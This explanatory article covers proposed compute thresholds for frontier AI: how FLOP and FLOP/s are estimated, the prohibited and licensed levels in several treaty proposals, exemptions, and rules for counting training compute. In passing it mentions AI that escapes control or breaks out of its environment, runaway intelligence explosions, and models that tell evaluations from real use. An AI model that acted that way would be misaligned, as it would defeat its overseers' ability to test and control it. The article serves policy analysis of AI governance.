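# Compute thresholds for frontier AI: which levels are prohibited, which are licensed, and how total training compute, post-training compute and FLOP/s are limited

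## What compute is and why regulators count it

A compute threshold is a legal limit on artificial intelligence, measured in computing power. Researchers have drafted several international agreements around such limits because they worry that companies will build AI far beyond human ability before anyone knows how to control it. The drafts typically set two thresholds for an activity. They prohibit the activity above the upper one, called the strict threshold. Between the strict threshold and the lower one, called the regulated threshold, is the regulated band, where a developer needs a licence or has to accept monitoring. Below that band, the activity is unrestricted.

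For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours halting the race to superhuman AI. Other proposals call the lower line the monitored, danger or frontier threshold.

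As of early December 2026, no international agreement limiting compute is in force. The latest meetings between the American and Chinese presidents produced an AI safety channel in September (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) and an understanding in November that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but no limit on compute.

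### Operations and operations per second

People use "compute" to mean chips, the speed of those chips, or the total arithmetic they do on a particular job. A treaty has to distinguish speed from total arithmetic because the two need different limits.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Total compute is counted in FLOP, while speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. A modest set of chips can complete a large training run given enough time, so a cap on speed does not by itself cap the total. Spelling varies between documents. Many authors write FLOPS for the speed, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) does, and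 others write FLOPs for the total.

One formula connects the two:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

A chip's speed can be calculated from its specifications. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference point, has 528 units for the kind of arithmetic that AI needs. Each unit performs 1,024 operations per clock tick, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, which gives about 990 trillion FLOP/s (the technical page *peak FLOPS* explains this rating). That figure is for 16-bit numbers. The chip runs about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, so a speed limit means little unless it specifies the number format.

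Utilisation is the share of that theoretical speed that a real training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for another calculation to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts the usual range for training language models at 20 to 60 percent.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of one Nvidia A100, an older chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at full speed for a week (604,800 seconds), it would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

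### How developers make and run a model

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. A training program sets the parameters by showing the model examples, measuring its errors and adjusting them to reduce those errors.

Pre-training comes first and has usually been by far the largest stage. The model picks up general knowledge by learning to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, often combined with images and other data. Post-training is any later training, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards successful attempts. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs, which does not change its parameters.

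For pre-training there is a well-known shortcut that estimates the compute without any knowledge of the chips:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. To make its prediction, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four. Some models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only the active ones.

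Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these numbers is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this estimate with a detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts and other complications. That calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the simple estimate is close enough for most purposes. Meta used 16,384 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, they would deliver about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and finish the training in about 68 days, which is plausible because large runs normally take two to four months. An inspector who knows which chips a developer used, how many and for how long can therefore check the compute implied by the parameters and tokens the developer declares.

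Inference takes far less compute per token than training, two operations per parameter instead of six, because the model only makes the prediction and skips the correction. A thousand-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, less than a second for one H100 at its theoretical speed. But a model has used as much compute on inference as on pre-training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, and a widely used model can go well past that point.

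According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pre-training. This shift is why some proposals limit post-training separately. It also helps explain interest in limits on hardware speed. Unlike a limit on total FLOP, which applies to the training of one model, a limit in FLOP/s applies to all the chips in a building, whatever they are doing.

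### Reading the powers of ten

The proposed limits run from 10²¹ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a wider range than it looks in this notation. The raised number is the number of zeros after the 1, so each increase of one multiplies the quantity by ten. Going from 10²² to 10²⁴ multiplies it by a hundred, and going from 10²¹ to 10²⁷ multiplies it by a million. If 10²¹ were a drive of one kilometre, 10²⁷ would be longer than a trip to the Moon and back. Many documents write 1e24 for 10²⁴ and 3.8e25 for 3.8 × 10²⁵.

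It helps to turn the totals into time. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need roughly this long:

| Total training compute | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 42 minutes |
| 10²² FLOP | 7 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 month |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80 years |

Frontier developers shorten the times in the last rows by using more chips. In July 2024, Elon Musk's xAI had 100,000 H100s in a single cluster in Memphis, which could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month at the same utilisation.

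Real models span much of this range. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the European Commission's example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which works out to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model. Llama 3.1 405B took about ten times as much. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. A model can be near the frontier with less compute, though. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. A reply in the thread narrows the claim to most of the Claude models released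 in 2026, so the very largest may have used more.

### The case for counting compute

Regulators are concerned with what a model can do, and they use compute as a stand-in for that. Compute has several practical advantages as a stand-in, and the most important for a prohibition is that a developer can calculate it before a training run begins. The shortcut formula needs only the planned size of the model and the planned amount of data, and a company about to commit tens of thousands of chips for months has good reason to have done the calculation already. A regulator can therefore ask for the number, and refuse permission, before the model exists.

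Compute is a useful stand-in only if it is connected with capability. The evidence for this connection comes from scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. As pre-training compute rises, the model's average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly enough for developers to forecast it. Lower error tends to go with better performance on real tasks, though this relationship is less smooth. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could hardly do arithmetic, and that the ability appeared fairly suddenly at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk. Every link is imperfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Some capability gains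 also take little compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of an OpenAI model whose score on a test of graduate-level science rose from 48 to 77 percent after a little reasoning training.

Compute is harder to game than test scores, at least in the short run. A developer can often raise or lower a model's score on a particular test without changing the model much, but staying under a compute limit means training with less compute, which with current methods produces a weaker model. As methods improve over the years, developers can train stronger models under the same limit.

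Compute is also easier to regulate than algorithms and data, which are easy to copy and hide, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes in *Verification of Frontier AI* that authorities can both detect and withhold this hardware, and that a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, so two governments have jurisdiction over roughly four-fifths of it. The owner of a data centre can also confirm how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or the design of the model. This may be what most attracts rival states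 to counting compute, since they will not hand over their best models for inspection.

Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler put the rental cost of the chips at about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, assuming an H100 costs $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. Their figures look low even at that price. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* sets out the standard conversion, which divides the total FLOP by the FLOP a chip actually delivers in an hour and multiplies the result by the hourly price. At 16-bit speed and 40 percent utilisation, this gives about $126 million for 10²⁶. On either estimate, a university laboratory would not cross a threshold at that level by accident. It could cross one at 10²², where the same calculation gives less than $13,000.

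Almost everyone would in principle prefer to regulate capability directly, but a model can be tested for skill in virology or hacking only once it exists. By then, a thief or a careless employee can copy its weights, which fit on a few disks. The tests are also not as reliable as they should be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in the real world, and adds that models now more often distinguish a test from ordinary use. Heim and Koessler propose using compute first, to pick out the models worth worrying about, and then capability tests to decide what precautions each of them needs.

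That division of labour fits the regulated threshold well. If a licence requirement catches a harmless model, its developer faces some paperwork and delay, and the examination that follows can correct the mistake. It fits the strict threshold much less well, because there a model is banned on a crude measure alone, without further examination. Heim and Koessler argue against letting compute alone determine which safeguards a developer must adopt, and a ban is the heaviest safeguard. Scher and colleagues accept the crudeness because, they argue, nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and a threshold set too high could end in catastrophe. They think it is better to set one that will sometimes stop a harmless model. Whether that is persuasive depends largely on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about that.

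## Prohibited and licensed levels in the main proposals

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have published at least six designs for an international limit on compute. All are meant to prevent uncontrolled artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Their strict thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of 1,000, and their regulated thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000.

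### The first designs

In 2023 the computer scientist David Dalrymple (davidad) outlined a scheme with a Frontier threshold and a higher Horizon threshold. He defined them by their consequences and gave no figures. Above the Frontier threshold, government or international inspectors would monitor a training run as it happened and could pause it if the model began to look too dangerous for the precautions in place. Above the Horizon threshold, training runs would be prohibited by default. A developer could get an exception only if it convinced a supermajority of an expert board that its safety measures were adequate and every country in the agreement consented.

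Both thresholds would rise slightly every day, because Dalrymple worried that developers would scale up all at once when a pause with a fixed end expired, and that capability would jump suddenly. The thresholds would fall when new discoveries made training more efficient. Most later proposals use either a fixed ban or a gradual rise, whereas this early scheme combined the two.

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, worked with the policy researcher Akash Wasil on the draft of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). Its strict threshold, the Moratorium Threshold, starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, and its regulated threshold, the Danger Threshold, starts at 10²¹ FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system between the two must show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. A separate clause bans human-level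 AI and superintelligence, however little compute they use.

Signatories would have to prohibit the development, possession and use of systems above the Moratorium Threshold by both armies and civilians. Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly forty times the permitted compute, so even keeping a copy would break the treaty. The lower Danger Threshold would also cover models that are tiny by current standards. The European Commission's example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters exceeds it by a factor of 75, and a firm that only ran such a model would be a regulated user.

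Miotti argues at length for having a cap but gives no derivation for the two levels. The argument quotes the heads of AI companies on the danger of what they are building and describes a race that none of them can leave unilaterally. The treaty text calls the two levels "imperfect proxies" and requires signatories to review the upper one at least once a year.

### Caps above the frontier

By late 2024 Miotti was running the campaign group ControlAI and was the lead author of a much longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, which is meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would use the time first to build international institutions that can survive rivalry between states, and then to develop a science of AI that people can control. David Wood, on the blog dw2 (*Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, 2024), lists the main rules of the first phase. They ban AI that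 can break out of its environment and AI that improves other AI at machine speed, and they require developers to have a valid safety justification before deploying a system. The first phase also introduces three licences, for training, compute and applications.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the thresholds from the plan's April 2025 edition. A developer needs a licence from 10²⁵ FLOP and may not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The plan also limits hardware speed, requiring a licence from 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) and prohibiting anything above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s).

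Miotti's strict threshold rose a thousandfold between the treaty and *A Narrow Path*, and the regulated threshold rose ten-thousandfold, although the same fear motivated both proposals. The most likely explanation is that the later plan relies less on compute limits. The treaty also banned human-level AI, but its only way to recognise such a system was to count FLOP. *A Narrow Path* directly bans particular dangerous abilities.

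Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) arrives at the same two totals but gives each a more distinct role. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. He distinguishes superintelligence from what he calls full AGI (artificial general intelligence), which combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, each at or beyond the level of the best humans.

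He proposes hard caps on compute to prevent superintelligence. No AI output may have more than 10²⁷ FLOP behind it, and no system may produce outputs at a rate above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly the theoretical speed of 100,000 H100s. He relies mostly on liability to deter AGI. A company that builds a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it does, even if the company was not at fault, and its executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence. He hopes this will keep companies from building such systems until they can show that the systems are controllable.

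He explains in a single footnote that he chose 10²⁷ because it exceeded the compute used to train any system by March 2025. He adds that a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a higher or lower limit. He also acknowledges that a compute limit is "a somewhat blunt tool" and that, unless it is quite low, it probably will not stop AGI powerful enough to disrupt society.

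Between the reporting level of 10²⁵ FLOP and the cap, the *Appendixes* to Aguirre's essay (2025) base a developer's heavier duties on how strong the model is in autonomy, generality and expertise. A model strong in only one of these needs no permission for training. Aguirre puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in this class because it was general but neither autonomous nor expert. A model strong in two must be on a national register before training. For a model strong in all three, a national authority must approve the developer's safety and security plan in advance. Only the top tier depends on compute, and models above the cap are prohibited until countries jointly agree to lift it.

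Aguirre would start before a treaty is in place. In his example, the US government cites national security and asks every company that uses American-made chips to stop runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. It also tells other countries that it may drop the pause if they refuse to follow. An agreement with China and other chip-making countries comes later, along with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

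*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and seven co-authors, is mainly about how to stop large training runs. They propose a "Compute Pause Button" that combines caps built into chips, registers that track where the chips go, and quotas on making and exporting them. They prefer a compute threshold to tests of dangerous capabilities because tests cannot catch failures nobody has thought of. They say little about where to set the threshold, but mention 10²⁵ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s as figures that regulatory proposals often cite, and suggest that experts meet regularly to revise whatever limit governments adopt.

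### A halt below the frontier

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues returned to a prohibition at 10²⁴ FLOP in a draft agreement for MIRI, with a regulated threshold of 10²² FLOP. The agreement is meant to postpone superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which might take decades. They consider alignment, the work of making an AI reliably pursue what its makers intend, far too immature for any gentler plan. The agreement has no end date, but governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and broadly agreed on methods that would work for a superintelligence, and once there were strong controls against misuse.

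The strict threshold is below the amount of training compute that developers near the frontier were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI estimates that a run at the limit would cost only about a million dollars. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below the existing maximum.

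Scher and colleagues' draft would let people keep using existing models, whereas Miotti's treaty, which has the same strict threshold, would not. On its own, this would let a developer get around the ban by improving an old model that had used far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft also prohibits post-training above 10²³ FLOP. It requires any group of chips faster than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. It also restricts research into better training methods, because developers could otherwise use better algorithms to make up for the limits on scale.

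MIRI later published a fuller explanation of the levels, which compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard. As evidence that the danger may be close, it notes that AI companies had begun saying they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. It also cites anecdotes from inside the companies of AI speeding up AI development.

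The same explanation considers two possible goals for a threshold. One is to prevent superintelligence and anything else unacceptably dangerous. The other is to prevent any advance beyond present models, which might appeal to someone worried about the effect of even modest improvements on jobs. MIRI has the first goal and hopes that the danger starts somewhere above today's best models. That would in principle leave room for some progress, but nobody knows how much, so MIRI sets its threshold where someone with the second goal might have put it.

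### The numbers side by side

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, compare eight proposals. Four are studies of how countries could verify an agreement, and they set no thresholds. The table below rearranges the other four, adds Miotti's proposed treaty of 2023, and fills one gap. A dash means the proposal has no such threshold.

| Proposal | Total training, regulated (FLOP) | Total training, strict (FLOP) | Post-training, regulated (FLOP) | Post-training, strict (FLOP) | Speed, regulated (FLOP/s) | Speed, strict (FLOP/s) |
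|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | – | – | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | Licence for changes that raise capability | – | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | – | – | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | – | 10²⁵ (doubtful) | – | – | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 10²³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100s) | – |

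Most entries agree with the original documents. Koopmanschap and Barten label one column "Miotti", which readers could easily take to mean the 2023 treaty, but their reference list shows that it refers to *A Narrow Path*. Anyone who attributes the column to the treaty will overstate the treaty's strict threshold by a factor of a thousand.

The 10²⁵ FLOP entry for *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is doubtful. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict threshold, above which training is prohibited. The document gives the figure only as an example from other proposals and says that crossing it would "trigger higher scrutiny", which describes a regulated threshold. The entry may well reflect the document's intent, since Koopmanschap is one of its eight authors and its stated aim is to prevent training above a critical level. But the text does not support citing it as a proposal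 to ban training at 10²⁵ FLOP.

The comparison gives no regulated level for post-training under Scher and colleagues' proposal. The table above lists their ordinary threshold of 10²² FLOP, which also applies to post-training because their draft defines a training run to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Aguirre's plan places a much lighter burden on developers in the middle band than the MIRI draft does, although Koopmanschap and Barten describe that band as licensing in Aguirre's plan and as monitoring in the MIRI draft. Aguirre asks a developer to register a run that reaches 10²⁵ FLOP and report its compute. The nearest thing to a compute licence in his plan applies to the hardware, since a cluster above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep computing. The MIRI draft's threshold is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's 10²⁵ FLOP, and no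 run above 10²² FLOP may begin until American and Chinese inspectors have both approved it in writing.

### A single threshold and a rising ceiling

Two further designs have no fixed prohibition. In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and recommended a "conditional treaty", under which a halt to development depends on what auditors find. Above a single compute threshold, auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and its management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could halt development if they judged the risk unacceptable.

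In effect, this is a regulated threshold with no prohibited level above it, so no model is banned for its compute alone. Stopping a dangerous model therefore depends entirely on the examination. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, no upper limit stops the run, so the objection in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* about failures nobody has thought of applies fully.

The other design is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. This small research group was known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that US Vice President JD Vance read, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Plan A has six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the plan as a deal between the United States and China, with verification, that bans runaway intelligence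 explosions, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Under the deal, progress continues below a ceiling that the two countries raise together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

Plan A is therefore a schedule whose main number is a year, whereas the other proposals' main numbers are amounts of compute. Larsen told Axios that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. During that time researchers would work on alignment, and governments would try to spread the power that AI brings and keep the process reversible. Rodriguez and Cox remark that the slowdown would still feel faster than any period in human history, and report that in the scenario only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

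Kokotajlo and Larsen were among those who commented on MIRI's draft before publication, so the two groups know each other's arguments well. They disagree about whether anyone can tell that the next step up is safe. A rising ceiling makes sense if researchers can use what they learn from each generation of models to judge the next. It also addresses the problem Dalrymple saw in 2023, that a pause may end in a leap. Scher and colleagues believe that no available method reliably predicts when a dangerous capability will appear. If they are right, every increase in the ceiling is a gamble, although raising it slowly, with time to assess the results of each increase, is surely better than the present race.

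### Who may exceed the strict threshold

Strict thresholds rarely ban everyone permanently. The most far-reaching exemption is in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes that a single institution, run for its member states under heavy security, be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would be subject to a moratorium, and the members would share the benefits fairly. Miotti's treaty cites this idea with approval in its introduction, but its articles contain no such exemption. They provide only for an international agency that researches how to control very powerful AI and may lift the moratorium once it has compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. *A Narrow Path* is closer to the MAGIC proposal, since, as Aguirre reads it, the plan directs all frontier development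 through one international body.

Critics of the consortium argue that letting it exceed a compute cap that binds everyone else is hard to justify at any threshold. In their view, the cap is needed because nobody knows how to safely build the AI systems it is meant to prevent, and an AI that escapes control is equally dangerous whether a company, an army or an international body built it. If the threshold is so low that crossing it is certainly harmless, countries will want to cross it for important projects of their own, and nobody can give them a good reason to refrain. If it is high enough for the danger to be real, the consortium should not cross it either. The critics add that people may accept that a system is too dangerous for anyone to build, but it is far harder to persuade a rival power to hold back while the consortium builds it.

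The point about persuasion seems to me stronger than the dilemma, because the dilemma treats danger as a matter of compute alone.

A developer without competitors can also take precautions that a company in a race cannot, such as stopping for a year when a test result looks alarming. Wood, on dw2, gives the main argument for a single builder, which is that better hardware and software will eventually put superintelligence within reach of many groups, so a pause cannot last and it would be better for a carefully chosen team to build it first, watched by the world's safety researchers. He still prefers a pause for everyone. A careful team could lose control of what it builds, and he thinks a pause could last longer than people expect, partly because narrow AI would help inspectors monitor it.

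Scher and colleagues make an exception for certain activities instead of for an organisation. The technical body that administers their agreement may authorise training above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, but the United States and China can each veto the permission. The critics' dilemma is much weaker here, because a large model that only steers a car may lack the dangers of a general model of the same size, though it is hard to be sure that the model does nothing else. Scher and colleagues also leave room for a version of the consortium later, since one possible condition for ending the halt is a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution.

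Under Aguirre's plan, nobody may exceed the cap until the countries in the agreement raise it. He would allow them to do so if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety. Dalrymple's scheme, which uses an expert board and requires unanimous consent, is the only one of these designs that lets an individual developer apply to cross the upper threshold with a general-purpose model.

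### Why the numbers differ so widely

Much of the thousandfold gap arises because the plans rely on the strict threshold to different degrees. Aguirre intends liability and safety rules to keep companies away from AGI long before they reach 10²⁷ FLOP, with the cap as a backstop to prevent the worst outcome if those rules fail. *A Narrow Path* likewise supplements its cap with bans on particular abilities. Scher and colleagues include no comparable safeguards, because they do not believe that a regulator could recognise a safe advanced system. Apart from restrictions on research, their plan relies on compute thresholds alone to stop anything dangerous, so the thresholds have to be low.

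None of these authors knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and they handle that uncertainty differently. Aguirre's initial limit is just above the amount developers had already used without disaster, and it can be adjusted. Scher and colleagues set theirs below that amount, and argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the loss of useful AI. Someone who expects clear warning signs before a catastrophe has little reason to accept their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

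Politics explains some of the remaining difference between the proposals. Aguirre presents his plan as minimally invasive because it places requirements on a handful of large companies and most buyers of computer hardware would never notice it. He says that he would also endorse *A Narrow Path*, but that it would take even more political will. His choice between them therefore depends as much on what he thinks governments will agree to as on where he thinks the danger lies. When a reader objected that MIRI's thresholds were far below any in existing law, the reply was that the group had "focused largely on the safety analysis part". Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist today and propose building up to it in stages.

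Even this proposal makes a compromise, letting the world's AI chips go on running existing models under supervision. The alternative considered was to decommission the chips and the factories that make them, so that a country that broke the agreement would need perhaps a decade to rebuild. It was rejected partly because a harsher agreement would be harder to get.

The higher caps offer less protection than when they were proposed, because developers now get much more capability from the same compute. Aguirre meant his cap of 10²⁷ FLOP to exceed the largest training runs, and it probably still exceeds most of them. Going by Anthropic's statement about its training compute, most of the Claude models of 2026 would have been well under the caps in *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*. If models at a tenth of the limit can already speed up AI research, a prohibition at 10²⁷ FLOP offers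 little protection by itself, and both plans depend almost entirely on their licences, liability rules and bans on particular abilities.

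## How total training compute is counted

Applying a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP requires a rule for which computation counts. A worked example below shows that the total for one small model can vary by a factor of fifty depending on the rule, even with accurate reporting. Existing rules use fairly similar methods to calculate the compute used in a training run, but they differ in how they treat earlier or separate computation that shaped the model, such as the training of a larger model that generated some of its data.

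### Estimating from the model and from the chips

A developer can calculate total training compute either from the model's parameters and training tokens or from the chips used and their running time, and the two results can differ.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the calculation from the model gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's 16,384 H100s have a combined theoretical speed of 1.62 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If, for illustration, they ran for 75 days at full speed, they would perform 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The actual total depends on utilisation. At 40 percent, it would be 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 11 percent above the estimate from the model. An outsider who knew only that utilisation usually lies between 20 and 60 percent could only place the total between 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

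Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. This is small compared with the gaps between the proposed thresholds, but it matters to a developer close to one of them. A run might come to 8 × 10²³ FLOP by one method and 1.1 × 10²⁴ by the other, so under a strict threshold of 10²⁴ the choice of method would determine whether the run was legal. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and that the regulator use their geometric mean (the square root of their product), here 9.4 × 10²³. An annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. Either mean is sensible for deciding which models to examine more closely. For a ban that is supposed to err on the side of caution, the higher of the two reported figures would make more sense.

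The calculation from the model can assign every operation to a particular stage of training, but it requires the model's design and the size of the dataset, which companies prefer to keep secret. The calculation from the hardware requires disclosing much less. It normally covers everything the chips did, so it can serve as an upper bound, but it cannot easily separate out work that a rule exempts. Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulators, and point out that a large gap between the two figures may indicate that a developer has left something out.

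*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulators, describes an even simpler ceiling. No single run on a cluster can use more computation than the customer used there in total. If that total is below the threshold, the cloud company can confirm that none of the customer's runs there exceeded it, without knowing what the customer was doing. The ceiling does not cover work the customer did elsewhere.

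The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to apply the EU's AI Act and its compute threshold, contain the most detailed official rules. Developers may use any estimation method if they believe the result is accurate within 30 percent, and they must document their assumptions. The margin is wide partly because a developer may have to make the estimate before training ends. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it runs from 7 × 10²³ to 1.3 × 10²⁴. That uncertainty does little harm when the consequence is a duty to notify a regulator, but a treaty with a prohibition would have to specify whether a training run is allowed when the margin of error includes the limit.

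### Number formats

Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so it matters whether an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its format. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends the same in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The reasoning is that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. Erben and colleagues agree that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers.

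In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If the conversion is proportional to the length of the numbers, as in the draft's measure of chip capacity, a 32-bit operation counts as two. An 8-bit operation would convert to half, but it still counts as one because the higher figure applies. Dalrymple's 2023 scheme weights each format separately, with 0.7 for a 4-bit multiplication, 1.0 for 8-bit, 1.2 for 16-bit and 1.3 for 32-bit. He regards the weights as negotiable and would like to base them on experiments that train the same model in different formats and compare the prediction errors.

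A run of 9 × 10²³ operations would come out as follows, if Dalrymple's weights applied to additions as well:

| Format | All operations equal | MIRI draft | Dalrymple's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 9 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| 8-bit | 9 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²³ |
| 16-bit | 9 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²³ | 1.08 × 10²⁴ |
| 32-bit | 9 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.17 × 10²⁴ |

The first two rules differ only for 32-bit numbers, which developers of large models now mostly avoid because computing with them is slow. Dalrymple's weighting probably tracks capability most closely, but it rewards developers who find a way to train with shorter numbers.

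Under any counting rule, anyone who calculates training compute from chip records has to know which number format the chips used. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation. With 16-bit numbers, the same chips would need more than two weeks. When chips use a mix of formats that the records cannot separate, Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the shortest one, which may overstate the total.

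They also discuss models whose parameters take up only about one bit each, so that additions replace most multiplications. They suggest that for these models the factor of six in the usual formula might fall to 0.16. This is hard to defend, because they derive 0.16 from the energy each operation uses. A developer could then perform nearly forty times as many operations under the same limit, and the threshold would no longer be a count of operations.

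### What belongs to a training run

All the rules count the operations that adjust the finished model's parameters, whether in pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The European Commission's general principle is broader: it counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions.

Failed experiments are the least controversial exception. Developers usually train and discard many trial versions before the final run. The Frontier Model Forum leaves these out because nothing from them goes directly into the final model, and the European Commission leaves out experiments that help only through what people learn from them. This is reasonable for a measure of one model, although the total may greatly understate the compute used to develop it. The MIRI draft is stricter and appears to count at least some discarded trials, because its definition of a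 training run covers large-scale searches in which a developer trains many versions to find the best settings.

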